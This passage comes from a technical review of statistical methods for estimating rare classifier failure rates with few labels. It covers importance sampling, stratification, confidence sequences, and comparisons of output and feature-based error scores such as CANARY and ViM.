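where q′_i comes from the score and τ is the share of uniform draws. No event can then count for more than 1/τ events. With τ = 0.1, the neglected pedestrian counts as about 10 events instead of 1,000, and its contribution to the variance falls by a factor of about 100. Every other image keeps at least 90% of its score-based probability, so the term Σ z_i / q_i rises by at most 11%. This is cheap insurance. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, introduced the idea under the name in his title, and *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses the same mixture to stabilise selection by model uncertainty.

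An auditor who can't decide between an output score and an internal-feature score can draw some images using each score and the rest uniformly. If each of the three methods supplies a third of the draws, every image has at least a third of the probability that the better score would give it, so Σ z_i / q_i is at most three times its value under the better score. He and Owen (2014) note in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* that equal shares give the best worst-case guarantee but become conservative with many components, and they optimise the shares instead.

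In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mix of uniform and score-based sampling. They first label some items to estimate where the model's errors are large, then pick the mix with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in the error estimates. On a US post-election survey, sampling by the uncertainty of a poorly trained model was less precise than uniform sampling, while the robust method was essentially never worse than either. But the opinions measured in that survey were common. At a rate of 0.001, a first batch of 500 random labels would contain half an event on average, which is very little data for tuning, so a fixed τ seems safer.

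### Combining strata with importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine the two methods in *stratified importance sampling*, which divides the pool into strata, gives each a number of labels proportional to its size, and draws images within each stratum with probabilities based on a score. It then multiplies each stratum's weighted estimate by the stratum's share of the pool and adds the results.

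The analysis assumes that the score-based probabilities are positive wherever an error can occur, the weighted results have finite variance, draws are independent, and allocation is proportional. It uses proportional allocation because Neyman allocation needs stratum variances, which are unknown without labels. Under these assumptions, the estimate is unbiased. One theorem shows that adding the score to stratified random sampling helps when it lowers the variance within strata on average, even if it raises the variance in some of them.

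Another theorem compares the method with plain importance sampling. Let w_j be stratum j's share of the pool, r_j its share of the draws under plain importance sampling, π_j its error rate, and T_j the variance within it of the weighted result R = z/(Nq). According to the theorem, stratifying does at least as well exactly when

Σ_j (r_j − w_j) T_j + Var(π_j) ≥ 0,

where the last term is the variance of the error rates across strata, weighted by r_j.

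The proof mistakenly takes the average of R within a stratum to be π_j. The average is w_j π_j / r_j, which equals π_j only if r_j = w_j. In the example with 95% of the events in the top 5%, the printed condition for stratifying to help holds when half of the draws are in each stratum. Yet plain importance sampling has a label saving of 5.3 and the stratified version has 1.02, because proportional allocation assigns 95% of the labels to the low-scoring images.

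When r_j = w_j, the condition only requires a variance to be at least zero, which is always true, so stratifying can't make the estimate worse. In practice, it is better to build the strata from something other than the score, such as brightness or camera, and use the score within each stratum.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. They measure relative efficiency, which is the same as label saving, for the classifier's overall error rate:

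| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified random | Importance | Stratified importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| MNIST | 0.99% | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 40 | — | 2.28 | 2.52 |
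| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

Only MNIST and CIFAR-10 are image datasets. On MNIST, the selection probabilities come from one minus the maximum softmax probability, so a plain output score saves eight or nine labels in ten. Even then, the standard error with 100 labels is about a third of the error rate. Adaptive importance sampling, which updates its probabilities as labels arrive, did better on MNIST, with savings of 10.3 and 12.8.

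Stratifying alone produced no saving on MNIST, as expected when allocation is proportional and errors are rare. It can help only if some strata consist largely of errors. The 2.57-fold saving on the proprietary data suggests that errors there fell in strata where, on average, about 60% of the predictions were wrong.

Some of the differences between methods are uncertain. The breast cancer test set has 285 cases, of which the classifier gets 7 wrong, so the results depend on where those 7 happen to fall. On Digits with 80 labels, importance sampling had the higher efficiency, 3.44 to 2.20, but the paper's appendix gives its efficiency as 1.65. On the proprietary data with 2,500 labels, the methods' savings are within each other's margin of error. It seems safe to conclude that weighting by a score helps most where errors are rare, and that adding strata usually helps a little more.

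### Using the score as a prediction

The auditor can use the score a second time, as a guess at each label. A *difference estimator* averages the scores f(x) over the whole pool and then uses the labelled images to correct the average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ_pool f(x_i) + (1/n) Σ_labelled (z_i − f(x_i)) / (N q_i).

Suppose the scores average 0.002 over the pool, twice the true rate. In a large random sample, the labels will average about 0.001 and the scores about 0.002, so the correction is about −0.001 and the corrected estimate is about 0.001, the true rate. The weights make the correction unbiased for any score function f.

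Li and colleagues give the variance for a design that decides separately whether to label each image, with probability a(x):

(1/N) { Var(z) + E[ (z − f(x))² (1/a(x) − 1) ] }.

The term Var(z) accounts for the pool being a sample. The best a(x) is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of f. When f = 0, the expected squared error is the event probability, so the best a(x) is proportional to the square root of that probability.

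For rare events, the prediction usually reduces the variance of the estimate only slightly. If the score is calibrated and the auditor labels images at random, the prediction reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the average score of the events. When 95% of the events are in a stratum with a rate of 0.019 and the score is the stratum's rate, that average is 0.018, so the auditor saves less than 2% of the labels. Using the same score to choose which images to label saves about 80%. Predictions help much only if many events get scores that are not small.

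Uncorrected predictions can also make the estimate worse. Image A in the running example has a pedestrian value of 0.17, which prior correction reduces to 0.006. If 0.006 is right, guessing zero gives an expected squared error of 0.006, and guessing 0.17 gives 0.033. Uncorrected predictions would leave the estimate unbiased but make it several times more variable than guessing zero would. Prior correction is therefore worth doing even when labels are available to remove the bias.

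*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds such predictions to an existing unbiased estimator for test items that the auditor chooses one after another. In their experiments, which include image classification, the confidence intervals reached the intended coverage with fewer labels than existing methods needed. The coverage guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not hold when a sample contains only a handful of events.

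### Intervals when events are few

The standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the sample. It fails badly for rare events. In the running example, the 37% of random audits that find no event get an interval from zero to zero, so the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem for random samples.

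A good score makes the problem harder to see. Suppose 95% of events fall in the top 5% of scores, and the auditor splits 1,000 labels equally between that stratum and the rest. The auditor finds 10 events in the top stratum and none below, where the probability of finding none is 0.97. The estimated rate is 0.001, with a standard interval from 0.0004 to 0.0016. But the lower stratum adds nothing to the computed standard error, because no events were observed there, although it accounts for half of the true variance. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the labels, also misses this variance, because resampling 500 non-events never produces an event.

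The auditor found no events among the 500 labeled images from the lower stratum, so by the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 0.006, which would contribute 0.0057 to the overall rate. If the stratum contained 1,000 further missed pedestrians, the true overall rate would be nearly 0.002, and the auditor would still find none of them 59% of the time.

Using the score improves the lower limit but not the upper limit. Ten events among 500 labels give an exact interval of about 0.0096 to 0.0365 for the top stratum, so its events alone make up at least 0.0005 of the pool. With simple random sampling and one event found, the lower limit is 0.00003. An auditor who wants to show that a failure is a real problem should use the score to choose which images to label, but one who has to certify that the failure is rare, without trusting the score, learns more from labeling images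 chosen at random.

### Stopping early

An auditor may want to stop labeling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this because they are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Checking after every label makes it more likely that at least one interval misses the true rate. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each label, with a probability of at least 95% that every interval contains the true rate, so the auditor can stop at any time and for any reason.

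One construction works like a series of bets against a candidate rate m. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake λ. After each random label, the auditor multiplies the capital by 1 + λm if the image is not an event, and by 1 − λ(1 − m) if it is. If the true rate is m, the expected multiplier is 1, so by *Ville's inequality* the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the auditor can reject m and every higher rate.

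For m = 0.003 and the largest possible stake, 997 labels without an event are enough to reject m, which matches the rule of three. But a single event would wipe out the capital. A stake of 0.5 lets the auditor continue after an event, but it raises the number of labels needed to reject m to 1,999 if no events occur, and each event adds about 460 more.

Lin and colleagues extend this to score-based selection. Before each new label, their method predicts the remaining labels from those already checked. It then chooses a stratum by mixing approximate Neyman allocation with sampling in proportion to size, and uses the new label to correct the prediction, as in a difference estimator. Bets in both directions give a lower and an upper limit. The confidence sequence stays valid even if the predictions and sampling probabilities are poor, because both use only past labels.

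They tested it on estimating the share of wrong labels in a dataset to within two percentage points, at 95.5% confidence. These are the median numbers of labels that experts had to check:

| Method | Kenyan wildlife | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequence, chosen strata | 603 | 790 | 1,394 |
| Confidence sequence, random | 814 | 980 | 1,539 |
| Earlier confidence sequence, random | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 |
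| Standard interval, fixed size | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 |

CIFAR-10N and ReImageNet are image datasets with corrected labels. Choosing the strata saved 9% to 26% of the checks, much less than changing the confidence sequence did. The standard interval used the true variance, which no auditor would know.

Two percentage points is twenty times the event rate of 0.001, so these counts are of little use for rare failures. For rare failures, selecting images by score makes the upper limit fall more slowly, because one event can count for as much as 1/τ events and the stake must be small enough that such an event doesn't wipe out the capital. With τ = 0.1 and no predictions, excluding a rate of 0.003 takes about ten times as many event-free labels as with random sampling.

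### Prevalence measurement at Pinterest

The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe has run every day for more than a year. It estimates what fraction of views go to content that breaks a given policy, and it selects items with weights

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from existing safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item selectable. In production, ν and γ are both 1. The system divides the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items, and it reports a standard interval together with a bootstrap.

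Compared with weighting by views alone, the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. These factors can differ greatly from the reduction in labels needed for a given precision, as a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, shows. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower, so the same precision would take about 3.4 times fewer labels. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. With γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than with γ = 1 because a few items with extreme weights dominated every estimate.

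The square-root rule explains the pattern. In the simulation, the odds that an item is a violation are proportional to (s/(1 − s))^4.5. For low scores, the square root of these odds is roughly proportional to s^2.25, so a γ of 2 is about right and a γ of 4 favours high scores far too much.

When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, as outdated scores would be, the interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

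The scale is very different from that of the running example. Each policy area uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, which lets the system detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. That many labels are affordable because a language model assigns them and people check a sample of its decisions.

No sampling method removes errors in the labels. If the true rate is 0.001 and the labeller recognises 90% of violations but wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, the measured rate is 0.0019. Correcting for this requires knowing the labeller's false positive rate, and measuring such a small rate takes many checked negatives. Human labellers make mistakes too. With the 50:50 split in the running example, a wrongly reported event in the top stratum adds 0.0001 to the estimated rate, but one among the low-scoring images adds 0.0019. Before accepting an unusual result, the Pinterest team sends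 the violations that influenced it most to experts. An auditor with 1,000 labels could have every reported event checked twice.

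## Evidence on which scores find errors and unfamiliar images

A classifier can mislabel an image from one of its classes, such as by labeling a pedestrian as a vehicle. It can also be given an image of something outside its classes, in which case any label it assigns is wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a crab that a classifier confidently labels "clapping". Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well a score detects each kind of error, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

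ViM, which adds a correction from the internal features to the energy score, was better than the maximum softmax probability at finding unfamiliar images but worse at finding errors. On ViT-B/16, Wang and colleagues found that ViM separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 0.962, against 0.894 for softmax. Shin and Kim used the same two scores to find misclassified images of known classes on another version of that network, and ViM reached 0.707 against 0.854 for softmax.

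### Misclassified images of known classes

The maximum softmax probability has been hard to beat for years as a score for finding errors and unfamiliar images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* that researchers were testing closely related problems with incompatible benchmarks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports that Jaeger and Lüth's group used a benchmark covering several datasets and kinds of shift, and that simple baselines such as the maximum softmax probability often beat complex methods on it. A later study of four biomedical image collections also found no advanced score that consistently beat the maximum softmax probability.

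The systematic analysis reaches a similar result with more recent scores. It compares about twenty of them on two networks, a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, with training sets of 10 to 200 classes. It uses rank tests to group the scores that are statistically tied for first place. For misclassified images, the leading groups on both networks consist mostly of functions of the softmax values, including the maximum softmax probability and generalised entropy (GEN).

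Shin and Kim give the most detailed figures. They compared CANARY with 19 existing scores on five ImageNet classifiers, using 77 test sets for each. Seventy-five of these are ImageNet-C, the ordinary validation images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The others are ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, and the renditions in ImageNet-R. These are some of the AUROCs for ResNet-50:

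| Score | Noise | Blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.852 | 0.828 | 0.554 | 0.824 |
| Energy | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.517 | 0.791 |
| ViM | 0.623 | 0.642 | 0.505 | 0.715 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.652 | 0.623 | 0.464 | 0.625 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.411 | 0.754 |
| Trust Score | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.420 | 0.780 |
| fDBD | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.552 | 0.837 |
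| CANARY | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.556 | 0.831 |

(fDBD measures how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries.)

All the scores are close to chance or below it on ImageNet-A, but ResNet-50 is a special case. The people who collected ImageNet-A kept photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so the set is unusually hard for that kind of network. On the other four classifiers, softmax reaches 0.62 to 0.70. The results for all five are:

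| Classifier | Softmax, all 77 sets | CANARY, all 77 sets | Softmax, ImageNet-A | Softmax, ImageNet-R | fDBD, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.684 | 0.827 | 0.856 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.554 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| Swin-B | 0.830 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.820 | 0.853 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.837 | 0.868 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.624 | 0.813 | 0.851 |

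On ImageNet-R, fDBD beats both softmax and CANARY on every classifier, but this doesn't prove that the internal features are responsible. The distance from an image's features to the boundary between classes a and b is |z_a − z_b| / ‖w_a − w_b‖, where z_a and z_b are the logits and w_a and w_b are the last layer's weights for the two classes, so anyone who has the weights can compute much of what fDBD measures from the logits. GEN, a pure output score, also beats the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-R for EfficientNet-B4, by 0.827 to 0.813, so some of fDBD's advantage may come from using more than the top class.

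Feature scores also vary widely between networks. Over the 77 sets, the Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 0.81 on ConvNeXt-B but 0.42 on ViT-B/16, where it ranks errors as slightly more typical than correct predictions. A relative version, which subtracts the distance to the mean of all training images, is the best of the 20 scores for Swin-B on ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday photographs (0.822, against 0.794 for softmax). But its average for ViT-B/16 on the 77 sets is 0.504. An auditor who has no labelled errors from the classifier being tested could easily choose a feature score that is useless for it.

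Shin and Kim's nearest-neighbour figures are inconsistent. Their summary table gives an average of 0.53 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.68 for EfficientNet-B4, but their detailed results imply about 0.73 and 0.76. Softmax does better on either set.

### What CANARY adds to softmax

CANARY combines softmax with the distance to correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Shin and Kim emphasise its reliability. Its AUROC at least matches that of softmax in 379 of 385 combinations of classifier and test set, and its largest loss is 0.0002. SIRC, which combines softmax with the length of ViM's residual, does as well as CANARY on ResNet-50 but loses up to 0.039 on other classifiers.

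The gains are small, however, averaging between 0.001 and 0.009 per classifier. The largest gain on a natural shift is 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R. The 385 comparisons are also not fully independent, because 375 of them use altered copies of the same validation images.

The neighbour distance alone detects errors with an AUROC of about 0.75 on ordinary validation images for ViT-B/16. Softmax reaches 0.88 on the same images and already contains most of the distance's information about errors. In Shin and Kim's experiments, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the distance's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, but this advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with softmax.

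They attribute the remaining gain to directions in feature space that softmax doesn't use, which is why CANARY discards the 512 directions with the most variation. One of their tests makes this doubtful. On Swin-B, where CANARY helps considerably, keeping every direction changes the combined AUROC by less than 0.001. Comparing an image with its predicted class seems to matter more. When the whole training set was the reference instead, adding the distance made the ranking worse than softmax alone for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A.

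CANARY helps most where softmax ranks errors poorly on ordinary validation images. Shin and Kim call this the *headroom law* and checked it on two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their fine-tuning. The version with a softmax AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.0008 on the shifted sets, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so the quality of softmax may not be what caused the difference. Still, the result suggests an easy check for an auditor, who needs only the developers' labelled validation set to estimate how well softmax ranks ordinary errors.

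The pattern partly holds on CIFAR-100. For two networks tested on corrupted images, CANARY raised the average AUROC by 0.004 and 0.001, while fDBD raised it by 0.009 and 0.013.

### A small test with few labels

The setup in *ShiftGuard* is closer to an auditor's situation because it fits the combined score to only 1,000 labelled images. It uses one ResNet-18, trained once on CIFAR-10, which misclassifies 708 of the 10,000 test images.

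| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.923 | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance to the predicted class's mean | 0.822 | 48 |
| Softmax and entropy combined | 0.924 | 8 |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding the distance made the combined score worse. The logistic regression could have matched the two-signal version by giving the distance a weight of zero, but it was fitted to data with only 76 errors, and it optimises the likelihood of the labels rather than the ranking that AUROC measures. On resampled test images, the loss in AUROC stayed between 0.035 and 0.049. The resampling doesn't show how much the result would vary if the network were retrained.

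The fitted coefficients suggest that the problem is the model's weak response to differences between softmax values near 1. Suppose two images have maximum softmax values of 0.999 and 0.9999, with all the remaining probability on one other class. If the classifier is calibrated, the first image is ten times more likely to be an error. In the fitted model, the difference between them changes the log-odds of an error by only about 0.06, while a change of one standard deviation in the distance changes it by 0.59. The distance therefore largely determines the ranking of confident predictions. *ShiftGuard* proposes a similar explanation but doesn't test it. Using the log-odds of the softmax value as an input might help, since the two images differ by 2.3 on that scale. CANARY avoids the problem by converting both signals to percentiles.

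A worse ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. *ShiftGuard* looks for a threshold at which the accepted predictions have an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence across all 315 rules it considers. Even with no errors, this requires at least 171 accepted images in the labelled sample. With 250 labels, entropy met the guarantee while accepting 71% of the test images, but no threshold on the distance or the three-signal score met it. With 1,000 labels, entropy accepted 85% and the three-signal score 81%.

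These results show that one simple distance can make performance worse. *ShiftGuard* does not test a stronger distance or shifted images, and Shin and Kim found most of the benefit on shifted images.

### Images of unknown classes

Internal features have a much better record here. Wang and colleagues tested ViM on classifiers trained on ImageNet, with four collections of images from outside its classes. These are the AUROCs for BiT, a convolutional network:

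| Score | Texture | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.571 | 0.842 | 0.773 |
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.636 | 0.848 | 0.785 |
| KL matching | 0.869 | 0.930 | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Residual length | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.816 | 0.806 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.866 |
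| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.839 | 0.915 | 0.909 |

KL matching compares an image's softmax values with the typical values for each class, so it needs only outputs. It is the best of these scores on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Those images have the smallest residuals of the four collections, so the part of the features that ViM adds helps little in detecting them. Texture images have much larger residuals, and there the residual length alone reaches 0.977. Internal features also do better on ImageNet-O, but for a different reason, which is that its creators selected images that fool existing detectors.

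On ViT-B/16, ViM improves on the maximum softmax probability by 0.068, but energy, which is also an output score, improves on it by 0.055. Comparing a feature score only with the maximum softmax probability would therefore greatly overstate the value of internal features on that network. ViT-B/16 was also pre-trained on a much wider range of images, so the ImageNet-O and iNaturalist images may differ less from its training data.

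The best score depends on both the network and the kind of unfamiliar image. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* sorts collections of unfamiliar images by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. On the convolutional network, output scores such as energy and the largest logit did well on the nearest collections, while fDBD and scores that compare an image's features with those typical of each class did better on more distant ones. On the transformer, the most consistent scores were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, and the error in reconstructing the features from a few nonlinear components.

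The study links these differences to neural collapse. VGG-13's features were close to collapse on some datasets, so the features of a familiar image lay near the mean for its class, and distance from the class means was informative. The transformer's features had collapsed less. This explanation fits the results, but the study compared only two kinds of network, one trained from scratch and the other pre-trained, so it can't separate the effect of collapse from that of architecture or pre-training.

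Its results also show that Monte Carlo dropout, which here averages the outputs of 50 random versions of a network, helps more when there are many classes. At finding misclassified images, it did worse on CIFAR-10 but better on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Scoring a million images this way would require 50 million passes through at least part of the network.

### Sparse autoencoder features

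*Sparsity as a Key* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a classifier's features and compares each image's activity pattern with the average pattern for its predicted class. When ViT-B/16 assigned an unfamiliar image to a class such as "bee", the image activated many of the same features as real bee images, but more weakly, and its activity was spread over more features. The score measures this difference in the shape of the activity pattern.

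On five collections of unfamiliar images, it had an average AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.876 for the relative Mahalanobis distance, 0.865 for ViM and 0.810 for softmax. Its main advantage was a lower FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Its FPR95 was 41.0%, compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 63.8% for softmax.

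That advantage is not very secure. According to the supplement, the autoencoder's size and sparsity were chosen because they gave the lowest overall FPR95, which is the same 41.0% reported as the result. A separate table includes the normalised distance from *Mahalanobis++*, whose results over the same five collections average to an FPR95 of 39.5% and an AUROC of 0.887, both better than the sparse autoencoder's. ViM was also better than the autoencoder when CIFAR-100 was the training set.

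The gap between output and feature scores also depends on the network. On Swin-T, a small transformer, the output score GEN had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.861 for ViM and 0.860 for the sparse autoencoder, which both use internal features. Softmax had 0.825, so switching to a better output score raised AUROC about as much as using internal features did.

For misclassified images of known classes, the sparse autoencoder that Shin and Kim tried in CANARY reconstructed the features slightly better than 256 principal components did, leaving 26.2% of the variance unexplained instead of 27.8%. However, the resulting distance was worse at finding these errors, with an AUROC of 0.726 instead of 0.766.

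### Pools that contain both

A real pool may contain both kinds of failure. The AUROC for all failures is then the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by each kind's share of the failures. Suppose the figures for ViT-B/16 at the start of this section applied to one classifier and one set of correctly classified images. ViM would have a higher AUROC than softmax only if more than about 68% of the failures were unfamiliar images. If 10% were, the AUROC would be about 0.86 for softmax and about 0.73 for ViM.

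An auditor usually won't know this share in advance, but drawing some labels with each kind of score would help to reveal it.

### Confident errors

Internal features should add the most on confident errors, but overall AUROC is a poor way to check this, because an error ranked among the most trusted 1% of images lowers AUROC only about twice as much as an error ranked in the middle.

AURC, which both *ShiftGuard* and Shin and Kim report, is more sensitive to these errors. It averages the error rate among the k most trusted images over every k. An error at rank i, counting from the most trusted of N images, adds about ln(N/i)/N to AURC. An error 1% of the way down the ranking therefore adds nearly seven times as much as one halfway down. Shin and Kim subtract the lowest AURC that any ranking could achieve with the same number of errors, and call the result e-AURC.

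Feature scores look much better on shifted images by e-AURC than by AUROC. The Trust Score matches or beats softmax in only 17 of the 385 comparisons by AUROC, but in 130 by e-AURC. For Swin-B on ImageNet-R, the Mahalanobis distance has a slightly lower AUROC than softmax (0.814 against 0.820), but its e-AURC is 13% lower (lower is better). It must therefore leave fewer errors among the images it ranks as most reliable, while ranking the rest less well.

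CANARY gives more direct evidence because it starts from the softmax ranking and reorders it. On the same images, it closes 11% of the gap between the softmax AUROC and a perfect score of 1, but reduces e-AURC by 20%. This suggests that using the distance to the predicted class moves some confident errors down the ranking of trusted images.

On the unshifted images in *ShiftGuard*, however, the distance is worse than entropy at finding errors. The 5,000 images it ranks as least likely to be errors include 48 errors, compared with 8 for entropy. On a separate labelled sample, the classifier's average confidence was 0.981, so at least 62% of its predictions there had a confidence above 0.95. The classifier therefore almost certainly made the 8 errors with high confidence.

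Testing how well a feature score ranks the errors among only the predictions above 0.95 would settle the question, but neither study reports this test. *ShiftGuard*'s 48 errors can't substitute for it, because many of them may be images that softmax would have flagged. The test also needs many labelled confident errors. With only 8, an AUROC of about 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.1, making it hard to distinguish from chance.

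Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect confident errors whose features are typical of the wrong class.

### What AUROC implies for estimating rates

AUROC alone doesn't determine the label saving, but *ShiftGuard* reports enough error counts to work it out for its overall error rate. The counts divide the test images into five strata, from the most trusted half to the least trusted tenth. If the auditor knew the error rates well enough to allocate labels optimally, the savings would be:

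| Score | AUROC | Label saving |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.923 | 2.7 |
| All three signals combined | 0.881 | 1.9 |
| Distance to the predicted class's mean | 0.822 | 1.5 |

Using entropy takes 37% as many labels as simple random sampling, and using the distance takes 66%. These figures are for errors that affect 7% of images, and they could be quite different for a rare event.

For unfamiliar images, FPR95 gives a rough estimate of how much labeling a score would save. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the auditor splits the pool in two at the FPR95 threshold, which flags 5% of familiar images. On BiT, ViM would flag 95% of Texture images and cut the labels needed by a factor of 5.4, while softmax would flag 23% and cut them by a factor of 1.1. On ImageNet-O, ViM would flag only 38% and cut them by a factor of 1.2. The saving depends heavily on what the unfamiliar images look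 like, which is usually unknown before the audit. More strata would increase the savings somewhat.

A score that ranks errors better can still be less well calibrated. In *ShiftGuard*, the two-signal score ranks errors better than the three-signal score, but the average gap between its predicted and observed error rates is 0.026, compared with 0.019 for the three-signal score. Both gaps are far larger than an event rate of 0.001, so an auditor couldn't rely on either score to estimate such a rate without labels.

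The error results also combine every kind of mistake. Of *ShiftGuard*'s 708 errors, 133 are dogs called cats or cats called dogs. A confusion with an event rate of 0.001 would account for 10 of the 708. If a score ranked all 10 last instead of first, its overall AUROC would fall by only 0.014, a third of the difference between the two-signal and three-signal scores, but an auditor looking for that confusion would go from finding nearly all the events to finding none. A fair test would compare a feature score with the event-specific output score, and an overall AUROC for errors can't show which is better.

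## Evidence on estimating rates with few labels

To find out which kind of score gives better rate estimates, researchers have to repeat the whole audit many times with each score on a pool whose true rate they know, and measure how far the estimates are from that rate. Few of the experiments on ranking errors do this.

### What a fair test holds equal

A fair test uses the same class priors, label budget and estimator for both scores, and measures the error in the estimated rate.

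Priors are easy to overlook because prior correction looks like a part of the output score. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, while road images are 93% vehicles, 5% bicycles and 2% pedestrians. In a pool of a million images, it calls 50,000 images bicycles, and 950 of these show pedestrians. It calls 930,000 images vehicles, and 50 of these show pedestrians. The auditor treats the two groups as strata and splits the labels by the square-root rule, using one of two scores. One is the softmax value for pedestrian, and the other is a probe on the internal features, fitted to the developers' balanced test images. Suppose the two carry exactly the same information, but only the softmax value gets the prior correction:

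| | Score if called bicycle | Score if called vehicle | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output score, corrected | 0.019 | 0.00005 | 5.4 |
| Feature score, uncorrected | 0.046 | 0.0025 | 3.3 |

Without the correction, the score for images classified as bicycles is only 19 times the score for images classified as vehicles, instead of about 350 times. The auditor therefore uses too many labels on the vehicles. In an experiment set up this way, the feature score would appear to need 64% more labels, entirely because of the priors. The bias would be larger still if the output side could also multiply a known prior by a miss rate from the test set. Both sides can do this calculation, since it needs only the predicted class.

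The label budget has to include any labels used to fit a score or to choose a threshold or layer. If an auditor uses 500 of 1,000 labels to fit a probe and can't reuse them in the estimate, the remaining 500 have to give an estimate at least as precise as all 1,000 would have given without the probe. Otherwise, the auditor would do better to skip the probe.

The estimator can matter more than the score, since a poor allocation of the labels can waste nearly all of a good score's saving.

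Finally, the test needs many repetitions. If two methods are equally precise and their errors follow a normal distribution, one will still look more than twice as precise as the other about one time in twenty when each is repeated 30 times. Estimates of rare events have much more irregular errors, so comparing them takes far more repetitions.

None of the studies below meets all these conditions at a rate near 0.001. Most of their classification experiments drew the pool from the same benchmark as the training data, so class frequencies were nearly the same in both, and prior correction would have made little difference to either side of the comparison.

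### Confidence strata and last-layer features

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, compared two ways of choosing images to estimate a classifier's accuracy. The first sorts the images by confidence and divides them into three strata. The most confident 80% of images get 20% of the labels, while the next 10% and the least confident 10% get 40% each. They chose these shares based on pilot experiments and did not count the pilot labels in the budget.

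The second uses the last hidden layer, and it doesn't try to predict failures at all. It looks for a sample that resembles the pool:

1. Divide the output range of each neuron into 20 sections.
2. Label 30 images at random.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five images, and keep the group that brings the sample's distribution over the sections closest to the pool's.
4. Repeat the third step until the budget runs out, then report the plain fraction of labelled images that the classifier got right.

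Li and colleagues repeated each audit 50 times at every sample size from 35 to 180. These are the label savings on MNIST, computed from the variance ratios in the paper. For the last three rows, they swapped the labels of two digits in the training data but tested on the original images.

| Training data | Error rate | Confidence strata | Last-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, LeNet-1 | 6.9% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
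| Original, LeNet-4 | 3.2% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Original, LeNet-5 | 1.3% | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 and 0 swapped | 20.5% | 0.31 | 2.0 |
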